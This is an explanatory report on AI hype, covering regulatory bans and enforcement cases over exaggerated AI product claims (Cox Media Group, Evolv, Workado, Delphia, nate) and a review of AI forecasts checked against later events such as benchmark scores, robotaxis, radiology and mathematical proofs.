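The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education from their faces, voices or other biometric data. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and covers job interviews. One reason stated in the law is that such systems have limited reliability, specificity and generalisability, the same three problems Barrett's team examined.

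The law makes an exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines add that pain and fatigue are physical states, so an employer may use software to detect a tired driver. The ban also doesn't cover software that infers emotion only from written text, because text isn't biometric data. A call centre may analyse its customers' tone of voice, but not its employees'.

A second ban covers software that uses biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It would cover a commercial version of the sexual orientation software described in an earlier section. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired data sets and some police work. It does not list personality, so a program that rates an applicant's conscientiousness from a photograph could fall outside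 both bans. However, the Act treats hiring software as high-risk and sets separate requirements for it.

Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, but not these bans.

Many of these products are still on the market. HireVue sells interview software that scores what applicants say. Amazon's Rekognition service labels faces with emotions such as "happy" or "angry", though Amazon warns customers that the labels describe how a face looks, not what the person feels. Smart Eye, a Swedish company, sells emotion analysis for testing advertisements and for use in cars. But Microsoft withdrew emotion labels from its public face analysis service in 2022, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

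### The phones that weren't listening

In 2023 Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster and marketing firm, began selling small businesses a service called Active Listening. The company told them that AI could pick out likely customers from conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, quotes the company's website: "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI."

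Cox coached its staff to tell doubtful customers that voice-related behaviour made up 40% to 50% of the data it used, and to name Amazon, Google and Samsung among 570 sources. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. Cox was buying lists of email addresses from data brokers and reselling them at a large markup.

The FTC alleges that the other two claims were also false. Cox offered territories with a radius of 10 or 20 miles, but the lists contained people from across the country, and only a fraction of them were near the customer's business. Cox also said that consumers had opted in by accepting terms of service when they installed an app. The FTC rejected that reasoning and said the service would have been illegal if it had worked as advertised.

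Cox agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms that had supplied or sold the service agreed to pay $25,000 each. The total of $930,000 is meant to compensate Cox's customers. The orders became final in August 2026. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) notes that none of the firms admitted wrongdoing, but for the next 20 years they must keep any evidence that contradicts their advertising claims, including their own tests.

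This case of AI washing involved no AI at all. It also shows how a false claim can frighten people who would never buy the product. When the sales pitch became public, some people took it as proof that their phones were spying on them, which is close to what Lee Vinsel means by "criti-hype".

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies made scanners that let people walk through without emptying their pockets. More than 800 American schools had them by the time the FTC brought its case in November 2024. The table compares some of the company's claims with the FTC's allegations.

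| What Evolv claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| The scanners detect all weapons | One reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student |
| They ignore harmless items | They flagged laptops, binders and water bottles |
| They reduce false alarms | After the stabbing, the school made its scanners more sensitive and the false alarm rate rose to 50% |
| They cut labour costs by 70% | Evolv later told customers that a more sensitive setting might require extra staff |

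The FTC also objected to Evolv's insistence that its product was not a metal detector. The agency called this "solely a marketing distinction", in a passage quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, because the scanners detect only metal. Their software may still help to tell one metal object from another, but how well it does so has to be tested. IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, found that a public report on the scanners had left out some of the worst results. According to the deleted passages, the system could not detect every knife, even at one of its highest sensitivity settings.

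The results of AI weapons scanners depend heavily on where they are used and how they are set. New York City tried them at 20 subway stations in 2024, after its mayor had called them "a game-changer". ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%. The scanners found 12 knives, according to CBS News, or about one for every ten false alarms.

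Schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, had far more alarms. In seven months the scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats in 145,460 scans, a rate of 23%. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, about one for every 272 alarms. Neither set of figures shows how many weapons the scanners missed, because guards have little reason to search people who don't set off an alarm.

The Dorchester figures come from Cera and Koppelman, whose *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* is mostly favourable to the company. Their publisher's investment fund owned Evolv shares at the time. They describe a Californian school district whose safety director tested the scanners before relying on them, as buyers should, by having police officers carry various weapons through. In a survey of nearly 1,900 people in Alexandria, Virginia, 84% disagreed that screening took too long, which supports Evolv's claim to be fast.

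Cera and Koppelman also report that weapons other than firearms fell by 72% in one Virginia district in the scanners' first year. Students may have stopped bringing them, but if the district was counting weapons that staff found, the scanners could also have lowered the figure by missing more of them. No firearms were found that year, which has the same two possible explanations.

### 98% accurate, or 53%

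Workado sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed that the program was over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had said that it developed the program using material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing.

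Suppose an editor checks 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by AI, and the program is equally accurate on human and AI writing. At 98% accuracy, it flags 98 AI articles and 18 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged articles are AI-written. At 53%, it flags 53 AI articles and 423 human ones, so only about 11% are AI-written.

Workado may keep selling the detector under the final order, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates to 28 August 2025. The company may also advertise the detector's accuracy, as long as it has what the FTC calls competent and reliable evidence for the figure.

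### Claims made to investors

Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled with the SEC in 2024 over AI claims they had marketed to people with savings. Delphia said its software could use clients' own data, such as their spending and social media activity, to spot promising companies before other investors did. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor", a claim it could not support, as Weiner (2026) recounts in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*.

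Delphia's penalty was $225,000 and Global Predictions' was $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. According to the SEC, Delphia told the agency's examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in this way and corrected some of its documents, but kept making similar claims until 2023.

U.S. prosecutors have charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app nate, with fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he raised over $40 million, partly through his claims about the app's AI. Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were completing customers' purchases by hand. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to improve it, but it never worked consistently. He allegedly restricted access to the screen that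 showed the automation rate and told people the figure was a trade secret.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The allegations remain unproven. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and was free on a $250,000 bond that let him live in Spain.

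Using human workers behind an AI product isn't fraudulent in itself. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) describes reports that about 1,000 workers in India had manually checked almost three-quarters of the purchases in Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where sensors are supposed to work out what customers take. Amazon called the reports erroneous and said the staff were reviewing the system. The legal question is whether the company told investors or customers something false about the workers' role, as prosecutors say Saniger did.

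### The SEC in late 2026

The SEC now brings fewer cases of every kind. According to Hodgkins, Abecassis and Minor (2025), in *SEC Focused On Fraud As Actions Markedly Declined In 2025*, it began 313 stand-alone enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, its activity was at a ten-year low, and it had lost about a fifth of its staff in a year.

The SEC still lists AI washing among its priorities. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that senior enforcement officials cited a case against a private start-up as an example of the "back to basics" work they want to do. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* reports that the SEC reaffirmed its commitment to such cases in its review of the year. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records that the head of enforcement repeated the "back to basics" message in May 2026, after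 an acting predecessor promised "quality over quantity" in March.

The low number of cases may not mean that the SEC has lost interest. The SEC says in *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. But a focus on fraud could leave out cases like Delphia's, in which the SEC did not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone.

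### Are the penalties large enough?

Enforcement deters exaggeration only if companies expect to lose more from it than they gain. Delphia's penalty was less than 0.4% of the $60 million funding round it announced in 2022. The comparison is rough, because its investors may have had other reasons to invest, but a fine of that size is unlikely to have worried a firm that expected AI claims to help it raise money. Prison is a much stronger threat, but prosecutors rarely use it, and they have to prove intent.

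Evolv paid no fine. Some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts, which made up about 4% of Evolv's recurring revenue by the company's estimate. Several school systems told reporters they were staying with Evolv, and Baltimore's had signed a $5.46 million deal while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology.

A year after the settlement, the company was growing quickly. Evolv (2025) reported annual recurring revenue of $117.2 million in September 2025, up 25% from a year earlier. Evolv (2026) reported that this had reached $132.7 million by June 2026, that quarterly revenue had risen 34%, and that the company had added 70 customers in three months. Customers may have stayed because the scanners were good enough for them, so the growth doesn't show that they still believed the old claims.

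Cera and Koppelman describe how Evolv's marketing became more modest, going from a promise to "end the active shooter and terrorist threat" to one of "creating safer experiences". They link the change to IPVM's reporting, which began well before the FTC acted.

Bad publicity and investors' reactions can cost a company far more than a regulator's penalty. In 2024 a short seller, who profits if a share price falls, accused the data company Innodata of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. Innodata's shares fell 30% and investors sued, though Weiner notes that the company clearly does work in AI. Evolv lost about $300 million in market value over an accounting error of perhaps $4 million to $6 million. Its investors seem to have cared more about the accuracy of its revenue figures than about how reliably its scanners detected knives.

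There is no good evidence yet on whether penalties deter other companies. Weiner counts 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of which included allegations of exaggeration, but the number of lawsuits can rise because more companies talk about AI, even if each one is more careful. A better test would compare how advertising for rival AI-text detectors changed after the Workado order with how advertising for similar software, such as plagiarism checkers, changed over the same period. If enforcement deters exaggeration, the share of advertisements with unsupported accuracy figures should fall more for the detectors than for the other products.

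### Could enforcement silence honest companies?

Some lawyers advise companies to say very little about what AI might do. Hodge quotes one who says companies "should only talk about what technology can do right now". Following this advice would keep a company from hyping its products, but also from disclosing well-founded plans that investors would want to hear about. Small companies would have the most trouble, since a large rival can more easily afford the tests and legal advice needed to defend a claim.

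This is a weak objection to the Cox and Workado orders. An honest company that buys email lists doesn't need to say that it listens to conversations, and one that sells a detector can test it before advertising 98% accuracy. Such orders may even help honest sellers by giving buyers less reason to discount advertised figures. The prosecutors in the nate case argue similarly that deceived investors may become sceptical of real breakthroughs.

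The objection is stronger in disputes over whether AI will noticeably improve a company's profits, which Weiner says are becoming more common. He defends companies against such suits, so he has an interest in the matter, but a manager can be wrong about future profits without having exaggerated. US law already gives listed companies some protection for forecasts that they label as forecasts and accompany with meaningful warnings, but not for false statements about what a product does today.

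Regulators can also act on more than advertising claims. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It objected mainly to what users might do with the tool, not to how Rytr had advertised it. Two of the five commissioners objected that the action could discourage innovation. After a change of leadership, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, but it still finalised the orders against Cox and its partners eight months later.

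## Claims and forecasts checked against later events

A regulator can test a claim about what a product does today but has to wait to check a forecast. Even a forecast that comes true may have been hype, if the evidence at the time didn't justify the company's confidence. Suppose ten companies each announce that their AI will certainly design an approved drug within five years, when each has a one-in-five chance based on the evidence. On average, two will succeed. Those two will look far-sighted, but they had no better grounds for certainty than the other eight.

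Checking the one-in-five estimate takes a long list of forecasts rather than a single outcome, because about a fifth of the events a good forecaster rates at 20% should happen. *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports a survey in which most respondents wanted a public, regularly checked list of predictions about AI. Several people and organisations already keep such lists.

### Scores that rose faster than expected

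Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* on a contest that his research group launched in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that the group had created. The best program at the time scored 6.9% on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, from a result released that day.

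The forecasters also expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the result was about 68%. But they were slightly too optimistic about a test of whether programs can recognise pictures deliberately altered to cause errors.

The contest's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some of them look overconfident. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting team, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The team gave about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026. Barnett (2021) put a similar question to the forecasting site Metaculus in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The best score by January 2025 was 94.8%.

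Forecasters did better after the first surprise. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH score of 69.6% in June 2023, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted a year earlier. Metaculus forecasters did about as well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a larger tournament from 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened.

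| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, although extending the current trend was more accurate than the typical individual in either group.

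### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

Events have also overtaken some forecasts from a newer panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts. In August and September 2025, the survey covered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The typical expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

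On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. They expressed "full confidence" that it was correct, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

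The proof came much sooner than the typical expert expected, but it doesn't show that the panel was wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen. The official answer for 2027 will still almost certainly be "no", because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* features Dan Mayland, who gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of this rule. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, about twice the panel's figure. He was influenced most by an early 2025 statement from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Panelists with low forecasts had mostly ignored such statements or dismissed them as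 corporate talk. Alpöge's proof used another company's model, so it doesn't vindicate Hassabis.

A stricter question can produce a very different forecast. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI "operating independently" will solve one and have the proof published in a journal. In one snapshot, the median forecast was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's search, so his proof would not count.

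The panel may also have been too cautious about software. In April and May 2026, it forecast the length of the longest programming tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' middle forecast as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

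### A million robotaxis by 2020

Forecasts about driverless cars were too optimistic. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis" on the road the following year, but at the end of 2020 it had none. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public that October, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

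In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) tracks 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017 about self-driving cars. Brooks finds that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 came true.

His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as self-driving if people help it remotely. Cars can depend on that help to keep moving. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that a backlog built up and cars blocked junctions. Remote staff also cost money, which reduces the saving from having no driver, a main attraction of self-driving cars. But a passenger in an otherwise empty car would reasonably call it driverless.

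The strict standard also helps Brooks's own record. In January 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years early, but he doesn't count his forecast as wrong. Many of his predictions also take the form "no earlier than", so they can't be wrong if the event never happens. They can still be too optimistic. Brooks thought electric cars might reach 30% of American car sales as early as 2027, but in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

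In a later update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) expects Waymo to expand from five American cities to ten in 2026. The company took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents. It paused driverless freeway rides again in November, when Fortune reported that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Their crash record, covered in an earlier section, is much better than human drivers'.

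The newer forecasts may also prove too early. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and LEAP's experts expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expected only 2.2%, because he assumed the share would double each year and that regulation and manufacturing would slow growth. Waymo was giving about 150,000 paid rides a week in autumn 2024. If total ride-hailing trips have stayed the same, half a million a week would be about 0.9%, close to the path Mayland projected.

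### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". *Should I have become a radiologist?*, an article by Kawthalkar, quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds that Hinton allowed ten years at most. That put his deadlines at late 2021 and late 2026.

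The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction from the advice. The advice was bad because American doctors usually spend about five years training as radiologists after medical school, so the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in the early 2020s if hospitals had followed it. Instead, the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts radiologists' average pay at $571,000 in 2025. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that 97.6% of 1,241 American training places were filled in 2026.

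Some of the evidence against Hinton is less relevant. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images. A Yale study in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* found that the number of American radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, but half of that period came before his prediction.

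The prediction has held up better than the advice. In 2021 no AI could do a radiologist's whole job. By 2026 software could find abnormalities, measure tumours, put urgent scans first and sometimes draft an interpretation, according to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026). Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* says that AI may read certain images more reliably on average than a skilled radiologist, but will make some mistakes a person wouldn't.

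Hinton was partly right about reading images but wrong about the date and the effect on jobs. His certainty was unjustified even in 2016, because although neural networks had become very good at recognising objects in photographs, nobody had shown that they could match radiologists across the range of scans a hospital produces.

### Who writes the code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (by September 2025). He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (by March 2026). He expected programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

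Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong for software in general. Microsoft's chief executive had said that April that AI wrote 20% to 30% of his company's code, and Google put its own share at about half in the autumn. Amodei said in October that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but that doesn't show that it was writing essentially all code everywhere.

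The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. If a programmer has AI write 900 lines for a one-time data cleanup, then writes 100 lines by hand for a product, AI has written 90% of her code but none of the product's.

Amodei could see how his own staff worked, so he had some evidence for a forecast about Anthropic. He had much less evidence about programmers everywhere, but he didn't limit the claim to companies like his. As a general forecast, it was an overclaim, although it was right about the direction of change and wrong by much less than the promises about robotaxis.

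### Two claims about Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved them. Weil deleted the post. Hassabis, whose company competes with OpenAI, called the episode embarrassing.

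GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding ten old solutions that Bloom's website had missed. Such solutions can be hard to find, especially when they use different terms or don't mention Erdős, so an accurate claim would also have been impressive.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem, and a much more famous one. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the most is five pairs, formed by two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large numbers of points, Erdős found grid-like arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

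In May, the outside experts checked whether the argument was correct. In October, they had to recognize that the ten solutions were old, which a computer check could have missed even while confirming that all ten were correct. That took someone who knew the problems and how the website worked. Bloom could do it quickly because the claim was public and specific.

The October claim is still false after the May result, because the ten solutions were other people's work. But the October mistake wasn't good evidence that AI couldn't do original mathematics, and the May result showed within seven months that it could.

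### 2.2 million new materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, which it called "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms would be stable, meaning they wouldn't break down into other compounds. DeepMind singled out 380,000 as the most stable. It also said that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

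The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's 380,000 predicted compounds in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so few people could make or use them. They also objected to calling the predicted compounds "materials", because to a chemist the word implies that a substance has a use.

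DeepMind stood by its claims. The 736 structures are evidence that the method can make correct predictions, but they are only about 0.2% of the shorter list. Checking the rest is slow, because a chemist may need weeks to make a single compound. A computer can check a proof much faster, which is one reason the Riemann claim was easier to settle.

Critics exaggerated too. Open Forum's *AI 'nothingburgers'* (2026) says that experts dismissed the results as "hallucinations", but Cheetham and Seshadri's criticism was milder. They had found no strikingly new compounds but expected the list to contain some. It would be fair to say that GNoME produced a long list of candidates of unknown value for chemists to investigate.

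### Are test scores underestimated and deployment overestimated?

In many of these cases, test scores rose faster than people predicted, and products spread more slowly. But the two kinds of forecast often came from different people. Professional forecasters, who earn money by being accurate, made many of the predictions about tests. Executives made the best-known promises about cars, and they could gain from a bold promise even if it later failed.

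The 2022 tournament is a fairer comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. They underestimated AI's test scores but were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed about 10,000. So people with nothing to sell can also expect deployment too early, although these technologies aren't AI.

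The strongest counterexample is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which checks 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Middle forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
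| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five forecasts of test scores were almost exact, and one was too high. The forecast of revenue, which is a much better sign of use than a test score, was too low by nearly half. The survey had given an outdated starting figure for revenue, but even tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion. The forecasters were hardly sceptics, since half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. However, revenue shows only that customers paid, not that the products did what the companies had promised.

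AI has generally spread faster where people can reach it through a computer they already own than where each use requires a vehicle, a permit or a hospital's approval. That would explain why driverless cars were late while AI revenue and AI-written code grew fast.

Easy access isn't always enough. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, said that its AI tutor would "revolutionise education". Students needed only a computer to use it, but Khan later admitted, according to Open Forum, that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event". The tutor was designed not to give direct answers, which may have put students off.

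The best-known predictions are also a biased sample, because people remember the most confident ones and the worst failures. The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030. They cover both AI's progress and its effects on employment and the American economy, so the answers will show whether the same forecasters were more accurate about the technology or its effects.
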